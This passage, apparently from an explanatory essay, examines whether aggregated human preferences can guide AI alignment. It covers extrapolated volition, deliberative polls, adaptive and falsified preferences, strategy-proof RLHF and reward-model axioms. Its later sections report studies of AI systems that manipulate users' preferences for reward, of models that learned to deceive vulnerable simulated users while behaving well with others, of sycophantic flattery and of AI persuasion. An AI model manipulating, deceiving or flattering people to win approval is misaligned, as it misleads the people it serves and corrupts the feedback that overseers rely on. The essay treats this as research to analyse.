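But Yudkowsky would let the designers try a few settings first. They could vary how far the system extrapolates and try two orders of working things out, to see whether people's wishes then cohere. This creates a problem like the one with Mill's panel. If designers keep adjusting a procedure until it produces agreement, the agreement is partly a result of their search. Yudkowsky recognizes this danger and limits the search to a handful of options. He also suggests a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the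 system off.

Wishes might also converge on something terrible. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20% of people turn out to be kind when extrapolated. The other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since they would lose nothing by allowing it. He considers this a real possibility but refuses to write a bill of rights into the system, because its programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone else. He also thinks he would get at least three rights wrong if he listed ten. He takes the risk of a terrible outcome as a reason to have an off switch, but someone who believes that torture is wrong whatever anyone wants will see it as a reason to reject the whole proposal.

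The result may also depend on the starting procedure. One programmer might think that Fred would grow wiser at a university, and another might prefer a monastery. Yudkowsky proposes starting from Fred's own idea of wisdom, letting the wiser Fred revise it, and repeating. This limits the influence of the programmers' ideals, but they still have to define the first step. He concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that different reasonable starting points could lead to different end points, each best by its own standard.

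### Does learning more make people agree?

Researchers can't observe an extrapolated humanity, but they can observe what happens when a few hundred people learn more about a subject and discuss it. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of the public answers a survey, reads briefing material, talks in small moderated groups, questions experts, and then answers the same survey again.

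The best-known American example is America in One Room, which brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend in 2019 to discuss five national issues, including immigration and health care. A control group answered the same questions without attending. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) reported large changes that brought Republicans and Democrats closer together. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from about four in five to about two in five.

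That is a large change of opinion, but whether it counts as more agreement depends on which group is considered. The Republicans moved towards the Democrats but became more divided among themselves. Opinions can also change without converging. Suppose 60 people in a town of 100 want to close a street to cars. If 20 supporters and 20 opponents swap sides after a debate, 40 people have changed their minds but the vote is still 60 to 40.

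Better information can destroy a consensus. Suppose all 100 people in a town support a dam because they think it will stop floods and do no harm. They then learn that it will wipe out the local salmon, and 30 of them turn against it. The remaining 70% support is a better guide to what the town wants than the earlier unanimity, which depended on the false belief that the dam would do no harm.

It is harder to show that a change of opinion is an improvement. The control group makes it unlikely that the week's news caused the changes in Texas, but participants may also have responded to slanted briefings, persuasive speakers or a wish to get on with the people at their table. People can also move closer together without the group becoming more accurate, as Lorenz's students did with their estimates. To find out whether deliberation improved opinions, researchers could test whether participants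 had learned true facts, and whether those who learned most had changed most. They could also repeat the event with briefings by different writers. If opinions moved the same way, slant in the original briefings would be a less likely explanation. But even a perfectly accurate briefing wouldn't settle how to weigh the interests of citizens against those of immigrants.

### The price of idealising

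Correcting a preference more thoroughly makes it less likely to rest on a mistake, but it also makes the result harder to check and gives more influence to whoever decides what the correction involves.

| Correction | How to find out what people would prefer | What the idealiser has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the guests about the bacteria | Ask them again | Which facts matter |
| Give a sample of voters a weekend of briefings and discussion | Survey them before and after | Who writes the briefings and which experts attend |
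| Imagine each person fully informed | Predict it, with no such person to ask | What counts as understanding a life and reasoning well |
| Extrapolate a wiser humanity | Trust a very capable AI system's prediction | What counts as growing wiser, whose minds to include and when to stop |

David Enoch suspects that philosophers choose such corrections to get the answers they already believe. As Sobel presents the argument, Enoch compares desires to a watch. Changing the battery makes sense if the watch is supposed to track the time, but not if the time is whatever the watch shows. Likewise, informing people's desires makes sense if desires are evidence of an independent good, but if desires are what make things good, it is unclear why uninformed ones should count for less.

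Sobel, despite his earlier attack on full information, thinks subjectivists can answer this. To find out which ice cream you like best, a tester might have you rinse your mouth between flavours. The tester needs no opinion about which flavour ought to win, because rinsing just ensures that you are judging the ice cream and not leftover toothpaste. In the same way, information ensures that people's desires respond to what an option is really like.

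Sobel adds that anyone who wanted to rig the result would hardly choose full information as the standard, since we can know so little about what a fully informed person would want. This is a fair defence of the philosophers' motives, but in making it Sobel concedes the other half of the dilemma, that the standard is hard to apply. Anyone can still claim to speak for the fully informed person, and nobody can check the claim because that person is imaginary.

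Economists have proposed ignoring choices that people make while addicted, and others have proposed removing the effects of bias. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that which conditions to exclude and what counts as full information can't be determined from a list of preferences, so any correction has to take those standards from elsewhere. The paper favors having AI systems represent people's values directly, including the reasons behind them, but acknowledges that this approach is still mostly theoretical. Someone would also still have to decide what counts as a value and what is merely a taste or an addiction.

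The dilemma is much less serious for small corrections. Almost everyone would agree that the guests should know about the bacteria, and the guests can say for themselves whether it changes their minds. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, too, a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes further than the friend would readily accept, because people predict badly and are too fond of interfering in others' lives "for their own good".

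Where a larger correction seems necessary, a developer can try several reasonable versions and compare the results. In the painkiller survey, one group of raters might hear from a pharmacist, another from a doctor who treats overdoses, and a third from patients with chronic pain. If nearly everyone in all three groups still chose the cautious answer, their agreement would depend much less on who had informed them. If each group chose differently, "what informed people prefer" would have no single answer until someone decided how to inform them.

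Kazeev and Phan consider another shortcut, asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. They regard this as better than simply asking people what they prefer, but only a partial solution, because people's existing opinions can distort their answers. They would check factual claims against reality, not against anyone's preferences, even informed ones. In the lemonade example, that means testing the well before asking the guests what they would like to drink.

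## What if the preferences were shaped or misreported?

Suppose all 200 workers in a company town say in a survey that they are happy with twelve-hour shifts. Some have never known anything else and no longer want shorter hours. They are sincere, although their circumstances have shaped what they want. Others would love to leave at five but say they are happy because they think the owner will read their answers. More facts, which were enough to change the wedding guests' minds, might not change anyone's answer here. A secret ballot would reveal what the frightened workers want, but the contented ones would vote for twelve-hour shifts again.

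### Wanting only what is available

In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour, and walks away. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made the fox the standard example of an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to a restricted set of options. If the fox's good is simply whatever he wants, he loses nothing by going without the grapes. Elster objected that the fox lost interest in the grapes only because he couldn't reach them, so his lack of interest can't justify keeping them out of reach. It also isn't evidence that the grapes are sour, because he would have called them sour whether or not they were.

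Elster didn't object to every adjustment of this kind. A man who will never be able to afford a yacht may decide to take up walking and gradually learn to love it. He knows what he is doing and why, whereas the fox doesn't notice its tastes changing.

Amartya Sen worried about people whose whole lives have been restricted. One of his examples is a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, conducted the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Sen thought the widows had come to regard poor health as normal. But they may have felt ill and learned not to complain, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

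Martha Nussbaum describes a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). In a desert area of southern India, she met women who had been severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this, because they knew no other way of living, until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then demanded clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Their earlier agreement that nothing was wrong was a very poor guide to how they were doing. Sen and Nussbaum both conclude that we should look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can eat properly and live a long life, as well as how satisfied they say they are.

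Critics reply that this can disrespect the people it is meant to help. An official who dismisses a poor woman's preference as adaptive is claiming to understand her life better than she does. Uma Narayan, in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), describes women in a religious community in Old Delhi who live in seclusion and wear veils outside the home. They complain about the veil, but they value the standing it gives them and know the consequences of refusing it. Narayan thinks that they are bargaining within narrow limits and that outsiders are wrong to treat them as dupes.

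Serene Khader develops this reply in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). A woman who eats last so that her husband and sons get more food may know that she is hungry and have judged that angering her husband would be worse. Her choice then shows which of two bad options she prefers, and the remedy is to give her better options. Khader still thinks some preferences are worryingly adaptive, meaning that they conflict with a person's basic flourishing, they formed under bad conditions, and the person would probably give them up under better ones. But she thinks suspecting such a preference justifies talking to the person, not overruling her.

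The same caution applies to AI. Neuman lists preferences "adapted to oppressive conditions" among the reasons for treating human preferences as evidence rather than as the final standard. But 95 raters who choose the cautious painkiller answer over the short one may simply be picking the better of two mediocre answers. A developer could check by offering them a third answer.

### What separates manipulation from education?

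The programme Nussbaum describes changed what the women wanted, but successful propaganda also changes what people want. If every influence on a preference discredited it, no preference would count, since everyone learns what to want from other people.

Asking people whether they are glad afterwards that they changed is an unreliable way to tell education from manipulation, because a skilled manipulator can make his victims glad. A cult's most devoted members, for example, may be the most grateful. Asking whether people would have agreed to the change beforehand can instead rule out real education, since a bigot might refuse any lesson that would cure his prejudice.

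It seems more promising to look at how the influence works. A teacher can tell her students what she hopes to persuade them of, show them the evidence and let them argue back. A salesman who invents a rival buyer can't admit it, because the trick would stop working. So an influence looks more like education if it gives people reasons they can check, still works when they know about it, and leaves them able to reject it. This is a matter of degree, because even an honest teacher chooses what to leave out, and a selection of true facts can mislead as much as a lie.

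### Unanimous in public, divided in private

The frightened workers in the company town are misrepresenting what they want because of social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Each person who does it makes the remaining dissenters look more isolated, which gives them a stronger reason to keep quiet.

This kind of agreement can collapse suddenly. Suppose all ten members of a committee privately want the chairman to resign, but each will say so only after enough others have. Two of them need one other person to speak first. The other eight need two, three, four and so on, up to nine. Nobody speaks, so the chairman appears to have unanimous support. Then one of the first two decides to retire and no longer fears the consequences of speaking. She speaks, so the other one does too, then the member who needed two, and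 soon all ten are calling for the chairman to go.

No one's opinion of the chairman has changed. Unlike people in an informational cascade, all the members knew what they wanted from the start. The outcome is very hard to predict. If the member who needed two allies had needed three, the revolt would have stopped after two speeches. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the fall of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many of their opponents.

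Researchers can sometimes measure how much people are hiding. Timothy Frye and colleagues did this in Russia in early 2015, for *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017). Some respondents saw a short list of political figures and were asked how many they supported, but not which ones. Others saw the same list with Vladimir Putin added. If the average answer were 1.2 for the short list and 2.0 for the longer one, the difference would suggest that 80% supported Putin, although no individual had revealed a view of him.

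The method put his support at about 80%, within ten percentage points of what people said when asked directly. Some respondents may have been hiding their opinions, but most of the public support seems to have been sincere. The true gap may be smaller, since the researchers found signs that the method slightly understates support. But sincere supporters weren't necessarily well informed. The government controlled the main television channels, so it could have shaped opinions that people then reported honestly.

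Raters may also have reasons to hide their views. If a company keeps only raters who agree with its judgements, as OpenAI partly did for InstructGPT, a rater who wants more work has an incentive to give the answers they think the company wants.

Other raters may have no settled preference to hide. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions about values without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, they found that the resulting inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so it wouldn't cancel out in a big group as random errors largely would. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, though we can't tell from this which verdicts were right.

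### AI systems that can change their judges

Poverty shapes people's preferences, but not as a way of gaining their approval. An AI system trained to maximise approval can score higher either by giving better answers or by changing what people approve of.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with a user called Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories:

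1. At first Bob doesn't want to see them, so showing him one scores −100.
2. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist.
3. He now likes conspiracy theories, so each further one scores +100.

If doing nothing scores 0, converting Bob at the start of a ten-step run scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. Converting him scores highest whenever there are more than two steps. Nobody has to program the system to do this, and Bob isn't lying when he gives nine good ratings out of ten. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar incentive, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

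Judging everything by Bob's original preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will do best by keeping him one. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also imagine a therapy chatbot that encourages a patient's unhealthy thoughts because he approved of them when his preferences were recorded.

Judging by a person's final preferences is no safer. In another example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health until she happily eats badly, which would have horrified her when she first asked for help. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing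 is often the only acceptable policy.

The scores alone can't show whether an influence is manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same scores can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. Bob's scores could equally describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves all the later ones.

An AI system has little opportunity to change a rater who compares two answers once, but much more to change someone who uses it every day. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Average approval would not reveal the manipulation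 in such a case, since 98% of users would see nothing wrong and the rest would give high ratings. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how common the problem is in real products.

### Flattery and approval

A system can also win approval through sycophancy, meaning answers that flatter users or agree with them regardless of merit. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 11 AI models on requests for personal advice. These included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all 2,000 cases, but on average the models' answers cleared the writer of fault in 51% of them.

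Cheng and colleagues then studied how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read either a sycophantic AI response or one that agreed with the forum. In another, 800 participants talked with an AI model for eight rounds about a real quarrel of their own. The sycophantic responses made people more confident that they had been right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the imagined quarrels and one point in the real ones. They also made people less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about 1.5 and 0.5 points respectively.

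Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher for quality in both experiments. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants and find that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

The Reddit readers had heard only one side of the story, and Cheng and colleagues note that the readers' verdicts probably reflect American norms. But unlike a user rating advice about her own quarrel, the readers weren't defending themselves. If a user will approve of an AI system that takes her side whether she was right or wrong, her approval is almost no evidence that the advice was good. The same is true of a consensus among a million such users, since each would be siding with herself.

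A later experiment, reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), found that flattery is rewarded only up to a point. It compared four versions of one language model. The ordinary version had no special instructions, the "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. In a test where a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

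Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 use one for feedback on their emails. Users found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. So user approval may discourage a developer from making a model more objective without encouraging more flattery. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

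The version people used also didn't significantly affect how often they changed their opinions or how good their final writing was. That seems to conflict with Cheng's results, but people discussing a four-day working week may have less to defend than people discussing their own behaviour. In both studies, users gave lower ratings to the AI that was more willing to disagree with them.

### How well can AI change people's minds?

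An AI can end up in agreement with people either by adopting their views or by persuading them to change those views. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

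The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had time to research them, and the best performers could win £1,000. The table shows how much opinions shifted compared with the control group, in points out of 100.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | How much more the AI produced |
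|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to short messages written at human speed.

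That suggests the AI's advantage came from how much it could say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted, compared with about 12 under the restrictions. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up. Influence is closer to education if people can check the reasons they are given, and these people mostly couldn't, at least during a ten- or fifteen-minute chat.

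In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The AI systems were instructed to persuade, and all the conversations were by text, so the results don't show how much an ordinary assistant changes people's minds or how an AI would compare with a fundraiser on the doorstep.

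Even a temporary effect could mislead someone who measures opinion soon afterwards. In these experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI. Suppose a town of 100 people is evenly divided over a proposal, and all 50 opponents talk to an AI that argues for it. At the same rate, 24 of them would switch, and support would rise to 74%. Even if everyone then answered a survey privately, the same AI would have caused all 24 changes of mind.

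### How a model could produce the agreement it is judged by

These findings suggest how an AI system trained on a majority preference could lead more people to share it. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer long answers, so the developer trains its system to give them to everyone. Each year, a fifth of the users who still prefer short answers get used to long ones and come to prefer them. The developer surveys its users annually, sees agreement rise from 60% to 84% over four years, and might conclude that its system is improving when only the users have changed.

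There is some evidence for each step. Cheng's experiments show that people may approve of answers that serve them badly. Williams and Carroll show that training on approval can teach a model to exploit this tendency, and Hackenburg and colleagues show that conversations with AI can change opinions. But none of these experiments followed real users through several rounds of training. Since the effect of one conversation mostly fades, the process would probably depend on people using the system repeatedly.

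A developer could check whether a system has shaped its users' preferences by comparing regular users with people who have never used it. If 84% of regular users preferred long answers but only 60% of newcomers did, the system might have shaped its users' taste, or people who dislike long answers might have stopped using it. The developer could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning newcomers to a system that gives long answers or one that gives short answers for several months, then asking both groups which they prefer.

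### Raters who lie to steer the model

Raters can also influence an AI system by misreporting their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work showing that RLHF can give them a reason to lie, because it can behave like the Borda count, which voters can manipulate. A method is strategy-proof if nobody can ever get a result they like better by lying. Strategy-proof methods deal only with misreporting, so the contented workers in the company town would still honestly choose twelve-hour shifts.

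*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care about how the finished system behaves. It assumes that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of an answer, such as its caution or length. In the worst case, a single rater can make one existing method produce an almost arbitrarily bad system by pretending to care a great deal about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

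Ensuring that raters can't gain by misreporting their preferences can also lower average welfare. Using the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, any strategy-proof method will sometimes achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible average welfare, where *k* is the number of raters.

The proposed solution relies on medians. Suppose five raters want levels of caution of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Both the mean and the median are 5. If the developer uses the mean, the rater who wants 8 can claim to want 23, which raises the mean to exactly 8. If the developer uses the median, the result stays at 5 despite her exaggeration.

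Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the same idea to the weight each rater gives each feature, while allowing for uncertainty about those weights. Their method is only approximately strategy-proof, but the possible gain from lying shrinks as each rater judges more pairs. The method also comes close to the best average result when there are many raters and enough data from each. It needs a lot of data because part of the error grows in proportion to the number of raters and shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons each one makes. With ten times as many raters, each would have to make about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep that part of the error from growing.

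The method also assumes that a system can adjust every feature independently. If more cautious answers are always longer, a developer can't choose the median caution and the median length separately, and the guarantee may fail.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that preferences are weighted sums of known features, but they find rules that are fully strategy-proof. One kind holds a separate vote on each question the system will face and counts only which side each rater takes, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating. Another is the lottery that adopts a randomly chosen person's preferences. A single model can imitate that lottery by varying its answers, giving each rater the same or very nearly the same average benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues call these rules "unanimous", but they mean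 only that the system does what everyone wants if everyone has *identical* preferences. The unanimity principle is more demanding because it also applies when people agree about one pair of options and disagree about the rest.

They even find that ordinary RLHF approaches a strategy-proof rule if raters always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions resemble those the system will face later. This differs from Kleine Buening's result partly because the scores are used differently. In Wojtowicz's model, the finished system chooses answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. The methods Kleine Buening and colleagues examine search for the behaviour with the highest score, so a small exaggeration can have a much larger effect.

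The lottery ignores how much people care. Suppose a policy would give 95 people 1 unit of welfare each and take 100 units from each of five others. It would do 95 units of good and 500 of harm, but the lottery would choose it 95% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how badly such a lottery can do compared with the best option. In four datasets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI responses, the loss was limited because such extreme conflicts didn't arise. Some people were still worse off than if the system had chosen at random.

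These proofs show what a strategic rater could do, but there is less evidence about what raters actually do. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites studies in which many online workers lied on screening questions to get better-paid tasks. Those workers lied for money, so the studies don't show that people lie to change how an AI system behaves.

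Hao and Duan propose another way to encourage honesty among workers who want their reports to carry more weight. In their example, a platform asks drivers whether a road is congested and later checks their answers against road sensor data. Workers whose reports were accurate get more influence in the next round. They prove that honesty is then the workers' best strategy, and that the platform's average shortfall compared with relying on its most accurate worker shrinks towards zero. Under a median rule that shortfall can persist, because the median never gives the most accurate worker full weight.

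The method requires finding out the correct answer later, although Hao and Duan show that it can tolerate some errors in the checking. In the painkiller survey, a developer could use it to reward accuracy about the dose, but not good judgement about tone.

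## Do reward models respect what their human raters agree on?

Even when every rater is honest, their agreement affects an AI system trained with RLHF only if the reward model's scores reflect their votes. Whether the scores match a unanimous preference depends on how freely the reward model can set them.

### From votes to scores

The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two answers' scores, *r*(A) and *r*(B), into the probability that a rater prefers A:

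P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

A lead of 1, for example, gives a probability of 73%.

Training looks for the scores that make a total loss as small as possible. Each comparison adds

ln(1 + e^(−(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)))

The loss is about 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if the two score the same, and 2.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points lower. A confident mistake therefore raises the loss much more than extra confidence in the right answer lowers it.

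Suppose 95 raters prefer A and five prefer B. If the reward model scores A and B equally, the total loss is 69.3. If A leads by 2.9, the loss falls to 19.9. If A leads by 6, it rises again to 30.2, because the loss from the five dissenting votes grows by more than the loss from the other 95 shrinks. The dissenting votes therefore stop the gap from growing. If all 100 raters had chosen A and there were no other data, a larger gap would always give a smaller loss.

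### Why the scores follow average win rates

Imagine a developer with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer any score at all. A hundred raters rank three answers:

- 60 raters: A, then B, then C
- 40 raters: B, then C, then A

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
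| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

An answer's Borda score is the probability that a rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative, which here is the average of its two win rates. Borda scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, which gives an answer one point each time a rater ranks another answer below it. Halpern and colleagues give a proof that, under these ideal conditions, the fitted scores always rank answers by their Borda scores. They trace the main step to a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

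If the model underestimated an answer's average win rate, raising that answer's score slightly would reduce the total loss. So when the loss is at its minimum, each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the answer with the higher actual average must have the higher score.

The fitted scores only have to match each option's average win rate. They imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. No three scores could reproduce every win rate in the table. A does equally well against B and C, which would require B and C to have equal scores, but everyone prefers B to C.

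Under the Borda rule, B comes first because nobody ranks it last, even though 60 raters like A best. Halpern and colleagues note that the rule favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, while its critics complain that it rewards blandness.

Later training can turn a small lead into a large one. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour. Ideal training would then multiply each answer's original probability by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If A and B started out equally likely, B would become 1.4 times as likely as A with β at 1, but 21 times as likely with β at 10.

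Under these ideal conditions, a reward model also respects unanimity. Suppose everyone prefers B to C. Anyone who prefers C to a third answer also prefers B to it, so B's win rate against every other answer is at least as high as C's. B also wins every direct comparison with C. B therefore has a higher Borda score than C, and so a higher fitted score. This holds whatever people's reasons for agreeing, so if all raters prefer flattery, the reward model will score flattery higher.

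### Majority labels and near-duplicates

Many developers reduce the votes to majority labels before fitting the reward model, as Lv and colleagues did with their experts' judgements. In the example, the labels record only that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so A ranks first, whereas B would rank first if the developer kept the same 100 people's vote shares.

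The Copeland rule also respects unanimity, but it treats a 60 to 40 vote the same as a 100 to 0 vote. The labels also leave out the dissenting votes that would have kept the score gaps small. Unless the developer limits the scores in some other way, the reward model's scores will imply far more certainty about A than the raters had.

Borda scores have a different weakness because they depend on which alternatives are in the pool. Suppose the language model that supplies the answers writes three paraphrases of B, and raters have no overall preference among the four versions. A still wins 60% of its comparisons. B now wins 40% against A, 100% against C and 50% against each of its paraphrases, for an average of 58%. A moves into first place even though no rater's preferences have changed.

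Language models often produce the same answer in many wordings, so this could easily happen. Removing exact copies is simple, but near-copies are harder to identify. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), who give each answer a weight that depends on how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. The four versions of B then share roughly the weight that B had alone. If A, B and C originally represented equally large regions, B returns to first place.

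The repair works only if the developer can say which answers are close. "Take two tablets" and "take twelve tablets" differ by a single word, so a measure based on wording would treat them as near-duplicates. The proof requires that people's preferences change only gradually as answers move apart, which would not hold for this pair under that measure.

### How a score can reverse a unanimous preference

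A real reward model can't store a separate score for every answer, because it has to score answers that no rater has seen. It calculates scores from features of the answers, using the same weights for every answer. Changing a weight to get one comparison right therefore changes the results of other comparisons.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, a linear reward model. Such a model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. They assumed that each rater's ranking also comes from a set of weights on the same features. They proved that the best-fitting linear model can score B above A even when every rater prefers A. This holds for the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses, even if the developer knows every rater's complete ranking.

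Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show how this can happen with an example that has only one rater. We can call the two features detail and warmth. The rater gives detail a weight of 0.5 and warmth a weight of 1. With suitable numbers, the three answers are:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Rater's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
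| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The rater prefers A to C and C to B. Suppose the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1, so the developer can change the weights' direction but not their overall size. Weights of about 0.45 and 0.89, which point in the same direction as the rater's own, would get all three comparisons right. But the best fit has weights of about 0.998 and 0.056, which puts almost all the weight on detail.

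| Comparison | Lead with the rater's direction | Loss | Lead with the fitted direction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.45 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| A over C | 0.40 | 0.51 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| C over B | 0.04 | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.74 |
| Total | | 1.68 | | 1.34 |

The fitted model scores C below B, although the only rater prefers C. This happens because B and C have nearly the same features, so reversing them adds only 0.07 to the loss, while favouring detail reduces the loss on the two comparisons with A by 0.40.

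The problem would disappear without the limit on the arrow's length. The developer could point the arrow in the rater's direction and make it a hundred times longer, which would give all three comparisons large positive leads and reduce the loss almost to zero.

Reward models don't usually have an explicit limit on how far apart their scores can be, but disagreement among raters can create one. If two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, the loss on that pair is smallest when A's score is 0.69 higher than B's. Widening the gap further adds more loss from the dissenting third than it removes from the majority. When raters disagree about enough comparisons, every way of widening the gaps between scores eventually increases the total loss.

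In a version of Ge and colleagues' example, two-thirds of raters like detail (weight 1) and like warmth more (weight 3). The other third dislike detail (weight −1) and don't care about warmth (weight 0). Answer A scores 2 on detail and 1 on warmth, B scores 1 on both, and C scores 0 on both. The first group therefore ranks them A, B, C, and the second ranks them C, B, A.

Because the groups' rankings are exact opposites, the loss is smallest when the scores are equally spaced, at about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. The answers' levels of detail are also equally spaced, at 2, 1 and 0, so a weight of 0.47 on detail and zero on warmth gives the best possible fit.

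Next, Ge and colleagues place a near-copy beside each answer. The copy of C is very slightly less detailed than C, and warmer by half that amount. The first group prefers the copy because they care so much about warmth, and the second group prefers it because they dislike detail. Everyone therefore prefers the copy to C, but the model gives warmth almost no weight and so scores the copy lower. If the copies are close enough to the originals, adding them barely changes the best fit.

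In both examples, the model reverses the ranking of two answers whose features are almost identical. This may be harmless if the answers themselves are that similar, but it would be dangerous if the features leave out an important difference, as they might with "two tablets" and "twelve tablets".

Complete agreement among 100 raters is rare, but the failure could matter more when there are fewer voters. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, as the voters. Some developers compare answers by written principles of this kind, and one answer will be better by all three much more often than 100 people will all prefer the same one. A reward model could then score an answer below another that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful.

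### Would a bigger model or better data help?

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem in principle. For any fixed degree, they construct a set of answers on which the best-fitting polynomial reward model reverses a unanimous preference. Two features and three raters are enough. The number of answers they use grows with the degree, from eight for a quadratic to 112 for a polynomial of degree ten.

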